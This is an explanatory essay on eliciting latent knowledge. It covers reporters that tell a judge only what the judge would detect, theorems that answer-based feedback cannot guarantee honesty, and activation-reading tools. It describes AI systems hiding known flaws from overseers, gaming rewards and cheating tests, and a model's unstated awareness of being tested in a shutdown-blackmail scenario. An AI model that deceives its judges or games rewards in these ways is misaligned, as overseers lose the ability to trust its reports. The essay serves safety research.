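When footage shows people who look safe and happy, Christiano and colleagues want to confirm the ordinary explanation, that the people are safe and working cameras recorded them. They want to rule out other explanations, such as that the camera faces a moving picture, that the people are actors, or that tiny computers control some of their neurons. The AI only has to avoid giving the ordinary explanation when it knows that explanation is false. It doesn't have to explain how the situation came about.

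They accept an AI that stays silent about events people have no way to ask about, and would let it attribute such events to chance. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines have influenced his neurons. An AI that attributes the choice to randomness passes, since people have no better explanation for such choices. Now suppose that Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris". People would explain this by saying that Bob knows the answer. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and supplied the word, an AI that credits Bob's schooling is unambiguously wrong.

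Under the guarantee, an AI that knew about the machines in Bob's brain and could describe them would have to report them whether Bob said "7" or "Paris", because almost any judge would object to a plan that put them there.

Even a complete list of questions can leave a known flaw hidden. In the formal setting of Friedl and colleagues, every question asks for the value of a variable, and the developers and the agent share the same variables, so the developers could in principle ask about all of them. But a plan might depend on 100 independent parts, each with a 1% chance of failing. The AI's best guess about each part is that it will work, so all 100 honest answers are reassuring. Yet the probability that at least one part fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An AI that has worked this out knows of a serious flaw and, under the guarantee, must report it. Honest answers would reveal the flaw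 only if one of the variables stood for "some part fails". Friedl and colleagues also leave out more general questions, such as those about what causes what.

### Knowing which question to ask

A longer list helps only if somebody thinks of the right questions, and the obvious question may not be enough. Researchers have described a case in which a plan permanently tampers with the SmartVault's camera, so the predictor can then forecast the footage without tracking the real diamond. To save computation, it might reuse the part of its model that represented the real diamond to represent the diamond on the screen. A direct translator that relies on this part will report that the diamond is in the room even if the real one is gone.

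The judge could instead ask whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering, or it could not have safely stopped tracking the real diamond. But in another plan, the vault might build a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can predict that the footage will look normal, but not what the second AI will do. It may then represent neither the theft nor the tampering, and the judge would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the camera.

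An AI with the guarantee would mention the tampering, or the second AI, without being asked, because either would turn most judges against the plan. The guarantee would not require it to say where the diamond is, since it does not know.

*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026), a paper on AI systems that take the initiative with their users, uses "unknown unknowns" for gaps that neither the user nor the system has yet framed as a question. It argues that an AI should raise these gaps as invitations to explore, taking care not to steer the user. The guarantee would help where the AI knows something the judge has not thought to ask about, but not where the AI has missed it too.

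Other AI systems could suggest questions. Christiano and colleagues imagine a debate in which two AI systems argue about a choice and support their predictions by using ELK to question a model. False alarms would do little harm, because a question about an imaginary theft would get an honest "no". Missed questions are more serious, because if neither debater brings up the second AI in the vault, the honest model is never asked whether the plan would build it. Solving ELK would make the answers in such a debate honest, but the debate's completeness would depend on how well the debaters search for questions.

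### One question to cover everything

Instead of using a list, a judge might try asking, "Would I withdraw approval if I knew what you know?" An honest "yes" would at least raise the alarm that the weak version of the guarantee requires, and further questions could find the cause.

This question is not narrow, however. It concerns a hypothetical judge who has learned everything the AI knows. Some of that knowledge may match no human concept, so somebody would have to decide how to teach it to the judge, and the order and emphasis of the lessons could affect the verdict. If one way of teaching the judge would lead to approval and another to refusal, the question has no single right answer. The AI also doesn't need an answer to predict the footage, because a verdict that nobody will ever give has no effect on the footage.

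If a plan is a plain theft, any sensible briefing would make the judge withdraw approval, so "no" would be an unambiguously worse answer to the question. But for many plans the judge's verdict would depend on the briefing, and Christiano and colleagues look for questions whose meaning is clear in all the relevant training examples.

The ambiguity disappears if the question refers to a definite event, as in "Would I withdraw approval if a jeweller tested the stone tomorrow and told me the result?" An honest answer would expose the replica, but not a plan that leaves the diamond alone and poisons a guard. Each concrete version specifies a particular test, so the judge again has to know what to ask about.

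Christiano and colleagues similarly place the question "How good are the consequences of action A?" well outside narrow ELK. Evaluating the distant future might involve deciding whether an alien form of life has moral value, and people may lack the concepts to do so. Christiano and colleagues propose replacing the question with a series of smaller choices about whom to trust. For example, a person could compare two possible versions of themselves tomorrow, one for whom the AI locked the door and one for whom it did not. By asking narrow questions, the person might learn that the version behind the unlocked door missed a meal, which is a reason to leave later decisions to the other version.

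The chosen version then decides whom to trust next, and the process continues until it reaches someone wise enough to judge the distant future. Each choice rests on concrete matters such as food and safety, but small mistakes could still add up over many steps. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as essentially unavoidable, since people already shape their future selves through everyday choices.

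### Subtle manipulation

A chain of trusted future selves is vulnerable to anything that changes a person's values without visible harm. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a person decides that paperclips are great and devotes their time to making them. When they review their reasoning, they find nothing wrong with it.

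Suppose an AI foresees all of this before the person watches the advertisement. Most people would refuse to watch if they knew where it would lead, so the AI knows of a flaw and the guarantee requires it to speak up. Narrow ELK doesn't require this, because it separates explanations that people can understand from everything else, but doesn't separate random noise from a clever scheme that works for reasons people don't understand. Solving narrow ELK therefore does not imply the guarantee, since an AI could meet all of ELK's conditions for narrow questions and say nothing about the advertisement.

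A person could still learn part of the truth by asking the right question. "Will I be making paperclips in five years?" is concrete, and the AI would have to answer it honestly. But hardly anyone would think to ask about paperclips before watching an advertisement. They might think to ask whether the advertisement will influence them in a way they would disapprove of. That question has no clear answer, because the person who disapproves today will approve in five years.

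Christiano and colleagues hope to prevent such manipulation without asking the AI to report it. They assume that manipulation is rare unless someone selects actions very carefully. Suppose the person might have watched any of a thousand advertisements and has no strong preference among them. The AI predicts what the person would think after each. If the person would regard a life of making paperclips as bad after 999 of them and good after one, the AI should go with the majority view. It does not need to know how the one advertisement changes the person's view, or even that anyone chose it on purpose.

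To do this, the AI has to predict what would have happened if other people, including the marketer, had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues say that this may require a step beyond ELK. Averaging can also go wrong when the normal situation is unusual. Suppose people reason well only in the atmosphere they are adapted to, and most other mixtures of gases would slowly drive them mad. An AI that averaged over all possible atmospheres would conclude that madness is the proper result of human reflection. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI depart from the average to favour conditions like the ones humans are adapted to, but not to favour whatever happens by default, since a manipulator may already have influenced that.

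Christiano and colleagues call this approach their current best guess, and find it plausible enough that they do not reject an ELK method for failing to detect manipulation. If the approach fails, protecting people from the paperclip advertisement would require either the guarantee or a more ambitious form of ELK.

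## Why training can produce an AI that reports only the flaws the judge would find

The guarantee leads to honest answers, so the remaining task is to train an AI that meets it. The obvious way is to reward the AI for reporting flaws. The AI sees a plan and either names a flaw or reports none. The judge examines the plan and the report, then decides whether the plan has a flaw. If the report matches the judge's verdict, the AI earns a reward, and training makes such reports more likely.

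A flaw is *detectable* if the judge ends up confirming it with whatever help the protocol provides, such as an opposing debater. Better protocols make more flaws detectable, but the AI's reward still depends on the judge's verdict. If the AI truthfully reports that a diamond is a replica and the judge sees every sign of a real one, the judge will record the report as a false alarm.

### How the two reporters work

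The Bayes nets that Christiano and colleagues use as a test case show how two very different reporters could get the same reward. The predictor's net has variables for the first part of the footage, the vault's actions, the rest of the footage and many of the things that happen in the building. To make a forecast, the predictor sets the first part of the footage and the actions to their known values, then computes a probability distribution over all the other variables, including the rest of the footage.

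The judge's net also has variables for the footage and the actions. Its other variables are familiar things, such as where the diamond is and whether the camera works. The judge watches the whole video, looks at the actions and infers what probably happened.

Both reporters fill in the judge's variables and report any value that would lower the verdict. The direct translator computes these values from the predictor's variables. The human simulator copies only the footage and the actions, then infers the rest as the judge would. Christiano and colleagues say the translator fills in what the human should believe, while the simulator fills in what the human would believe.

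Some invented numbers show how far apart the results can be. Suppose the judge thinks that one plan in 10,000 involves a perfect swap, and cannot follow the actions in this plan. The footage would look the same with or without a swap, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the judge's estimate unchanged:

P(swap | footage) = P(swap) = 0.0001

The predictor traces the effects of the actions through the vault's machinery and calculates a 99% probability of a swap. The translator uses that probability and reports the swap. The simulator has access to the same computation but calculates a probability of 0.01% and reports no flaw.

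If a clumsy swap leaves an empty pedestal, the judge's inference matches the predictor's, so both reporters report the theft and receive the reward. Christiano and colleagues note that the simulator is in some sense the correct way to produce the training labels, because people made those labels by watching videos and drawing conclusions.

### A thousand plans

Suppose developers train an AI on 1,000 plans, 100 of which have a flaw, and the judge can detect every flaw. The AI gets one point for each report that matches the judge's verdict. The translator and the simulator both report the 100 flaws and clear the other 900 plans, so each scores 1,000 points.

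The developers then deploy the AI on 1,000 new plans made by a more capable planner. The AI knows of flaws in 50 of the plans, but the judge could confirm the flaws in only 10. The translator reports all 50 flawed plans, while the simulator reports only those 10 and clears the other 40.

The simulator is still right about 960 of the 1,000 plans, so its 96% accuracy looks good. But it has reported only a fifth of the known flaws, and it omitted the ones people most needed its help with.

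### When the judge makes mistakes

Now suppose the judge misses five of the 100 flaws in training, even after hearing about them. The translator still reports all 100. The judge confirms 95 and marks the other five as false alarms, so the translator scores 995. The simulator predicts the judge's mistakes, reports only the 95 and scores 1,000. Training now rewards the simulator more than the translator, instead of rewarding both equally.

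If the judge also wrongly objects to three harmless plans, the simulator gains three more points by raising the same false objections. The AI that training favours would then lack soundness as well as completeness.

In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the writer Scott Alexander uses a list of questions to explain the problem. Someone asks an AI the questions and trains it by marking true answers as right and false ones as wrong, but is mistaken about one of them. The rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" then fits every mark, while "tell the truth" fits all but one.

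The judge's mistakes matter only if the AI can predict them. A simulator can't predict which flaws the judge will miss at random through a lapse in attention, but it can leave out flaws hidden in the vault's wiring if the judge always misses those. Paul Christiano lists predictable errors in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* as one reason why training might favour an AI that games its reward. A commenter on that post adds that correct labels can have a similar effect, because people can word a correct answer in many ways and an AI that has to reproduce the human's own wording needs a good model of how the human thinks. Christiano's remedy is to penalise only answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative.

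Christiano and colleagues do not regard labelling errors as the main obstacle. A training method that favoured the translator when the labels were perfect would still favour it despite some mistakes, a tolerance they call a margin of error. In the example, a built-in advantage of ten points would outweigh the five that the translator loses. If the translator could be learned from 10,000 labels, for instance, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable. But the hardest cases may need far more data, because the translator may be complicated, and some shortcuts for learning from less data could favour the simulator.

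Developers could also try to collect a billion labels without a single error. This might be possible with enough care, but that much care over every label could cost too much. They could instead look for the few labels that push training most strongly towards the simulator, then recheck or discard them. To find those labels, they would need some cases where they knew the two reporters disagreed.

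### A planner that looks for silence

In the deployment example, the simulator clears 990 plans, of which 40 are flawed. A plan picked at random from these would have about a 4% chance of being flawed. But a planner looks for the plan with the best verdict, and plans that deceive the judge may look better than honest ones.

Suppose that actually protecting the diamond causes some visible disturbance, such as a guard briefly blocking the camera, so sound plans score at most nine out of ten. A plan that feeds the camera a perfect picture scores ten. If even one of the 40 hidden flaws is of this kind, the planner will choose a plan with such a flaw, and the chance of a bad outcome rises from 4% to 100%. With the translator, the judge would hear about all 50 flaws, and the planner would have to choose among the 950 sound plans.

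Training the planner on the judge's approval makes the problem worse, because each round rewards whatever got past the judge in the previous round. The deployed plans may contain a larger share of undetectable flaws than the training plans did. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the same effect in AI-written safety research. They argue that optimising it for human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the AI isn't attempting sabotage.

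### Letting the trickster supply the label

One fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the judge. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted human operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Because the operator planned the trick, they can say what really happened even when everyone else believes the footage.

Suppose that people could think of 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the camera is working. Even if the two are equally clever, the observer's task can be far harder, because the operator needs only one trick that works and the observer has to guess which one it was. For example, if the operator encrypts a message, an identical person who sees only the encrypted text might need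 an exponentially long time to recover it.

A reporter that simulates the observer now loses points. If the developers in the invented example add 100 of these tricks to their training plans, and the operators label them without error, the translator scores 1,100 and the simulator still scores 1,000. The operator may occasionally fool the AI too. The translator then also gives a wrong answer, but it loses no points for anything it knew.

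The breaker responds by proposing a better simulator, a reporter that still uses only human concepts but makes the best inferences it can from the footage and actions, rather than copying the observer's hurried guess. It would answer like an observer who had time to check all 100 vulnerabilities and found that the plan used number 9. Perfect inference would take an impossible amount of computation, because the reporter would have to break every code, but it only has to do as well as the translator on the training plans.

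Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor correctly forecasts normal footage despite the operator's hack, the AI was probably able to identify the vulnerability. The new reporter can then identify it too, since a human devised the hack and it makes sense in human terms. If the AI misses the hack, so does the translator. The translator and the new reporter therefore both score 1,100, and the labels again give no reason to prefer the translator, which is the honest one.

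The translator and the new reporter give different answers when the AI finds a trick that no operator could have planned. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the vault's memory through a property of transistors, under conditions that look harmless because people do not know the physics involved. The translator would report that the camera no longer shows the room. The new reporter looks for an explanation in human terms, finds none that involves tampering, and reports no flaw. At most, it would treat the actions as something a human operator had hit on by accident, with results that surprised both the operator and the observer.

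The repair still helps. Suppose human operators could have devised 25 of the 40 tricks that the judge missed in deployment. The new reporter would then disclose 35 of the 50 known flaws instead of 10. The other 15 would stay hidden, and a planner that searched for unflagged plans would find ones that contain them.

### What the counterexample refutes

None of these cases involves an AI that has the guarantee and still answers dishonestly. When the simulator says nothing about a swap that the predictor used to forecast the footage, it fails to report a known flaw, so it lacks the middle version of the guarantee. If asked whether the diamond is in the room, it also gives an answer the AI knows is wrong, so it fails ELK's third condition. It lacks both the guarantee and honesty, as one would expect if the guarantee implies honesty.

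The counterexample refutes a different claim, that if an AI does well in a protocol that rewards reporting flaws, it must report every flaw it knows of. A protocol might have excellent judges, strong opponents and a perfect record in training, yet still produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues have proved more generally that no feedback strategy based on behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent. Christiano and colleagues conclude that training must also favour some reporters for reasons other than their answers.

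How often real training would find the simulator is a separate matter, and many researchers are more hopeful about that.

### Whether honesty comes naturally

Christiano's post on the naive strategy gives the case for hope. Suppose an AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, having inferred that executives of the companies have been in extensive talks over the last month. It has already done the difficult part, and to answer honestly it only needs to put what it has inferred into words. There may be a simple way to do this that works for every question. Training on questions that people can answer might teach the AI this method, which would then also work on questions they can't answer. From seven years of conversations, Christiano's impression was that a large fraction of the optimists among machine-learning researchers expected some strategy to make smart enough models generalise like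 this.

He worries that predicting people might be just as natural. An AI that already has to predict humans in its work can reuse that ability to game its reward, but it may have to learn honest translation from scratch.

The discussion under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* adds a reason why an AI might report honestly in unfamiliar cases even if it could not make good decisions in them. Translating its picture of the world into someone else's terms takes the same behaviour every time, while making good decisions does not. A sceptical commenter roughly estimated a probability above 80% that experiments on whether honesty generalizes would give a negative result. The commenter argued that developers can reject answers that contradict each other, but that complete honesty would be only one of many policies that pass this test. Consistent answers might pass however inaccurate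 they were.

A more recent argument for optimism concerns reward instead of simplicity. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI in which a model answers a request and then writes a *confession*, a second output rewarded only for honesty. Admitting to a bad answer doesn't reduce the reward for that answer. Suppose a coding model has a 10% chance of solving a problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. If the confession's judge would accept a false confession half the time and an honest one more often, the model does best to cheat and then admit it. Barak and colleagues call honesty the "path of least resistance", since a model that cheated on purpose can show how it did so. In one of their experiments, confessions became more accurate even as the model learned to fool the same weak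 judge with its answers.

The argument depends on how likely the judge is to accept a report of "no flaws" compared with a truthful report of a flaw. The judge can confirm that a test was rigged by reading the code, but may be unable to follow the evidence for the swap in the SmartVault. If the judge would accept "no flaws" 99% of the time and confirm a truthful report of the swap only 60% of the time, training rewards the AI more often for staying silent about the swap. A commenter on Barak and colleagues' post similarly objects that, in the worrying cases, an AI confesses whatever a human would have concluded from the easily measured signals, and that checking its claim that all is well is as hard as checking the original work.

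Another commenter doubts that training builds a reporter from nothing. Before they are trained to be helpful, language models learn to imitate many kinds of people, possibly including a character who honestly reports everything it has done. Training would then only have to strengthen that character, and a few wrong labels would do little harm. One reply is that random mistakes might cancel out, but consistent ones would not. Every label that rewards the honest character also rewards a character that says what a human would say, and the judge's consistent mistakes reward only the second. The honest character would therefore have to start out stronger. It might, because developers already train models to behave well in general. But predicting what a human would say is a large part of how language models first learn, and reporting on their own internal workings is not.

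Developers might also make simulation harder by keeping the AI uncertain about how the judge checks each plan. A simulator would have to guess what the judge can see, and would sometimes be wrong, while an honest reporter wouldn't need to guess. Training would then penalize a simulator that stays silent whenever it expects the judge to miss a flaw. But a more cautious simulator could report every flaw that any human check might reveal. It would avoid penalties in training and still not report the transistor attack.

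Even if honesty did generalise, developers would have trouble confirming it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that directly measuring how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones requires some way to evaluate performance on the hard ones. They see two ways forward: understanding generalisation well enough to predict it, or improving human evaluation until it covers the hard tasks. Until then, the judge's scores could mislead developers. In the invented example, the judge would give the simulator 1,000 points on the 1,000 deployed plans and the translator 960.

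## A proof that feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty, and what it leaves open

Friedl and colleagues prove that a translator and a simulator can tie whenever a judge makes no mistakes in training but could make one afterwards. The tie therefore does not depend on the imagined vault or the invented scores in the earlier example.

### A diagram of an AI and its judge

The proof uses *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of variable. Circles stand for facts about the world, as in an ordinary net. A square stands for a decision the AI makes, and a rhombus for the reward it earns. An arrow from a circle into the square means the AI can see that fact when it decides.

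In one of their examples, an AI predicts whether snippets of code are correct. A circle, Y, represents whether the code is correct, a square, D, represents the AI's answer, and another circle, E, represents a human engineer's verdict. The reward, U, is 1 if the AI's answer matches the engineer's verdict and 0 if it doesn't. In training, the engineer can tell whether each snippet works, so an arrow runs from Y to E. Later the AI is given adversarial snippets, which contain failures too subtle for the engineer to find. The arrow from Y to E disappears, and the engineer has to guess from whatever else they can see.

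Neither version has an arrow directly from Y to U, because developers who don't know a fact can reward an AI only for agreeing with someone's view of it.

The move from simple snippets to adversarial ones is a *distributional shift*, a change in how probable some variables' values are or in what those variables depend on. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives a policy, or way of answering, for every possible shift. The agent is *robustly capable* if each policy earns the highest expected reward available. In their example, an AI is rewarded for reporting the weather correctly. It then learns that its wind gauge has jammed and always reads "no wind". A robustly capable agent stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from its other instruments.

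### Truthful answers and honest answers

An answer y to a question about Y is *truthful* if Y = y. It is *honest* if the agent considers no other value more probable. In symbols, y is honest if, for every possible value ŷ,

Prᴬ(Y = y | o) ≥ Prᴬ(Y = ŷ | o)

Here Prᴬ stands for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world, and o for what the agent observes when it answers.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who relies on linesmen to call offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. If they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, his call is honest but not truthful, because he lacked information. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest but wrong, in his case because he had the information but a bad model of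 the world.

An agent with neither problem is truthful exactly when it is honest. Friedl and colleagues prove this for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer affects the reward only directly, not by changing anything else the reward depends on. They build on Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent must have nearly correct probabilities if it does nearly as well as possible under every shift. If the agent's observations settle the value of Y, the correct probability of the true value is 1. A capable enough agent will therefore give that value a probability above one half, which makes it the agent's best guess.

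So if developers could always reward the truth, they would also reward honesty. But in the code example they reward agreement with the engineer.

### Two theorems about fallible judges

In their first theorem, Friedl and colleagues prove that if the judge makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the AI's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the judge's verdict.

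Some invented numbers show why. The AI thinks there is a 90% chance that a snippet contains a bug, but also an 80% chance that the engineer will pass it. The honest answer, "incorrect", therefore has an expected reward of 0.2, while "correct" has 0.8. A robustly capable agent always takes the higher expected reward, so it answers "correct". Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*. This is a more general name for the human simulator, because the judge may be a machine or a person with machine help.

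In the second theorem, the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some under a shift that training leaves out. The training method is also *indifferent*, meaning it may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares the goal of saying whether the code is correct with the goal of saying what the engineer would say. As long as the engineer is always right, the best policies for one goal are also the best for the other. An agent that perfectly matches the engineer under every shift earns full reward in training, so an indifferent method may produce it. On adversarial code, it still matches the engineer but does very badly at telling the truth. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an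 agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

### The theorems applied to flaw reports

To apply this to flaw disclosure, let Y be whether a plan has a certain flaw, D the AI's report, and E the judge's verdict at the end of the protocol. If training depends only on the reports, and the judge would err somewhere outside training, nobody can be certain that the AI will report every flaw it knows of. The same conclusion follows from the second theorem. A training method that was certain to make an AI report every flaw it knows of, in answers as well as plans, would also be certain to produce honest answers, which the theorem rules out for indifferent methods.

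Debate and similar protocols change what the judge's verdict depends on. When an opponent points to the faulty line in a snippet, the engineer can check it, which restores the arrow from Y to E for that snippet. A better protocol leaves fewer situations in which the judge errs, but the theorem requires only one. The theorem also allows any shift in any variable, including one in which somebody bribes the judge. No real judge is right in all such cases, so the condition that the judge sometimes errs almost always holds.

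Economists have found ways to make people reveal private information even when nobody can check it. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, each bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain why such mechanisms do not solve ELK. The auction works because the winner receives the object, whereas an AI in use may gain nothing from an honest answer. Training has to give the AI a goal that keeps it honest anyway. Developers could keep rewarding flaw reports after training, but the judge deciding the rewards still couldn't confirm the hidden flaws.

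### What the proof takes for granted

Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if it may produce either "for all the developers know". The second theorem's conclusion is therefore close to its premise, because once the method may produce any capable agent, it only remains to show that one of those agents is a simulator.

The paper's abstract states the result without this condition, as a limit on every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. That is broader than the theorem, because a training algorithm can favour one agent over another even if the feedback depends only on behaviour. Two neural networks that give the same answers in training earn the same reward, but gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, might reach one of them far more easily. If somebody proved that it always reached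 the honest one, that would show the method was not indifferent between them, even though the feedback was.

The second theorem also gives no probabilities. It shows that a method may produce a simulator, which is true whether this happens in every run or in one run in a million. Developers can therefore learn a good deal about the risk from experiments on how honesty generalises, even though the experiments can't reduce it to zero.

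The first theorem has a stronger conclusion, that no robustly capable agent is honest, but it applies only to agents that earn the maximum reward. It doesn't cover the translator in the thousand-plan example, which scored five points below the maximum when the judge missed five flaws. Real training usually stops short of the maximum too, so it could still produce the translator.

Other assumptions favour the developers. Friedl and colleagues assume that the judge reasons from a correct model of the world and errs only for lack of information, which they admit is too optimistic. They also assume that the AI and the developers share variables and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. So even an AI that understands "bug" exactly as the engineer does can become a simulator. Dropping the assumption of shared variables would not help, because it is unclear what an honest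 answer would be to a question about something absent from the AI's model.

The best way round the proof is to let training depend on something besides the answers. Developers could favour reporters with a certain internal structure, or try to read what the AI knows from its internal activity.

### Penalties on the reporter

Christiano and colleagues explore the structural approach by adding a penalty to the reporter's loss. They assume that the training labels contain no errors, so the translator and the simulator answer equally well, and training picks whichever has the lower penalty. They look for a property that always gives the simulator a higher penalty than the translator.

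Complexity is an obvious candidate, because the simulator must contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while the translator only needs to record how each human concept appears in the predictor's network. Common techniques such as stopping training early already penalise complexity to some extent. Developers could go further and train a separate reporter for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds, so that the translator would have very little to record.

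But the simulator's complexity depends only on the human's net, while the translator may need to be more complex when the predictor is. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor represents the room in terms of low-level physics. The translator has to identify atoms from fields, then molecules, then solid bodies, and finally people. If the predictor's concepts are different enough from human ones, imitating a person becomes simpler than translating.

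A penalty on *computation time* looks more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning about the whole scene, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking things up may be slow too. But a bigger predictor has also done more inference that the translator can reuse, so size alone doesn't determine which is faster.

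The counterexample is a training set that is too easy. If a person's reasoning about the training plans takes little computation to reproduce, the simulator may still be faster than the translator. Adding hard problems helps only if the predictor has solved them. The simulator could not decode an encrypted message, but the predictor probably could not either, and then the translator would have nothing to look up. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage. They would also accept a weaker result, in which the fastest reporter uses direct translation as one of its internal steps, because researchers might be able to extract that step.

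Developers could also penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The penalty would count all the computation the predictor does before the values the reporter reads are ready, plus the reporter's own. In one example, a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and long afterwards the screen rips on camera. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator must wait until the predictor gets to the rip, because its answer depends on whether a person would notice anything.

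To defeat this penalty, Christiano and colleagues change the order of events. Their robber first tampers with the camera in a way that nobody will ever detect, and will steal the diamond only if the theft can go unnoticed. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, although the robber may or may not go on to steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can stop there and report that the diamond is safe.

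Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which means something only in that predictor. If the predictor changes, the translator produces gibberish, but the simulator still works as long as it can find the footage.

A simulator can fake this fragility. It can memorise what the intended predictor looks like, check a randomly chosen variable before each answer, and give nonsense if the check fails. Memorising the predictor takes many parameters if it is complicated, but few if it is enormous and simple to describe, like a simulation of countless atoms that all obey the same laws. Christiano and colleagues do not regard even this case as fully settled, because the predictor must also store which arrangements of atoms are likely, which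 includes everything it has learned about people.

Finally, developers could penalise inconsistency between answers about different plans. Two plans might have nearly the same actions and footage, except that signs of tampering are visible in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that plan, it has probably based its answers on what a person could see. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A weak verifier who questions two cooperating provers separately can check far more than one who questions a single prover, because neither prover knows what the verifier has asked the other. Separate questioning is also much more powerful than having two provers compete, as in debate.

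The breaker replies with a reporter that works out how to look consistent under every check a person could apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone could establish the truth. And because the checks depend mainly on how people reason, passing them might take little computation however large the predictor becomes. They describe their argument as far from conclusive, and think some consistency check may still give the translator a large advantage.

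Each penalty fails in at least one imaginable world, so none is a worst-case solution. But they fail in different worlds. The penalty on complexity fails when the predictor's concepts are far from human ones, and the penalty on working with many predictors fails when the predictor is easy to describe. Christiano and colleagues first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss function that favoured the translator. By the end, they thought several of their ideas could handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental obstacle remained.

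### Putting internal activity into words

Other researchers try to read what a model knows from its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers run the original model on some text and save its activations at one layer. They then give the oracle a prompt that contains the layer's number, a few placeholder symbols and a question, such as whether the text is positive. At each placeholder, they add a saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

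h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, all with known answers. Some questions concerned the instructions a model had received. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 *tokens* (the word fragments that language models process) that came before or after the passage that produced the activations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took 10 hours on one high-end chip, so the computing required need not prevent such a method from being competitive.

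They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. When the secret was an instruction hidden in encoded text, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Across four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three. Their training included no activations from models with secrets, so these results are evidence that the skill generalises.

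But the oracles often guess wrong. Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty, so they tend to give an answer even when they have little evidence. The researchers also knew every secret in advance, and a person could understand each one, so the tests don't measure how well an oracle would do on facts nobody could check.

An activation oracle is in effect an ELK reporter. Training it on questions with known answers leaves the same doubt as in the SmartVault example. An oracle that has learned to say whether a statement is true might report what the examined model believes, or what the people who wrote the labels would believe.

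An oracle might also report its own beliefs. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) presents evidence that such tools may need training on the same data as the model they examine, as would be expected if they partly describe what they know. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle just reconstructs the input text and answers from that. They trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then showed each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. The oracles' accuracy was about 14% on three open models, compared with about 5% without the training, and 35% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Those facts were not in the text, so the oracles must have read some of them from the activations.

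Natural language autoencoders are trained without labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Closer reconstructions receive a higher reward. No human decides whether a description is true, so this training doesn't reward the tool for repeating a judge's mistakes.

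It doesn't reward faithful descriptions either, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. A description could omit the swap of the diamond if the swap barely changed the numbers, or include a falsehood that helped the rebuilding. In their evaluations, the descriptions still became more informative during training.

The same tool revealed something a model had not disclosed. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic placed it in a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the model refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned that the scenario might be a test, but the tool's descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario and a safety evaluation. The tool detected such awareness at a rate above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in most of them the model almost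 never expressed it. A developer who learned this would trust the refusal less, so the unstated awareness comes close to being a flaw that the model knew of and did not report.

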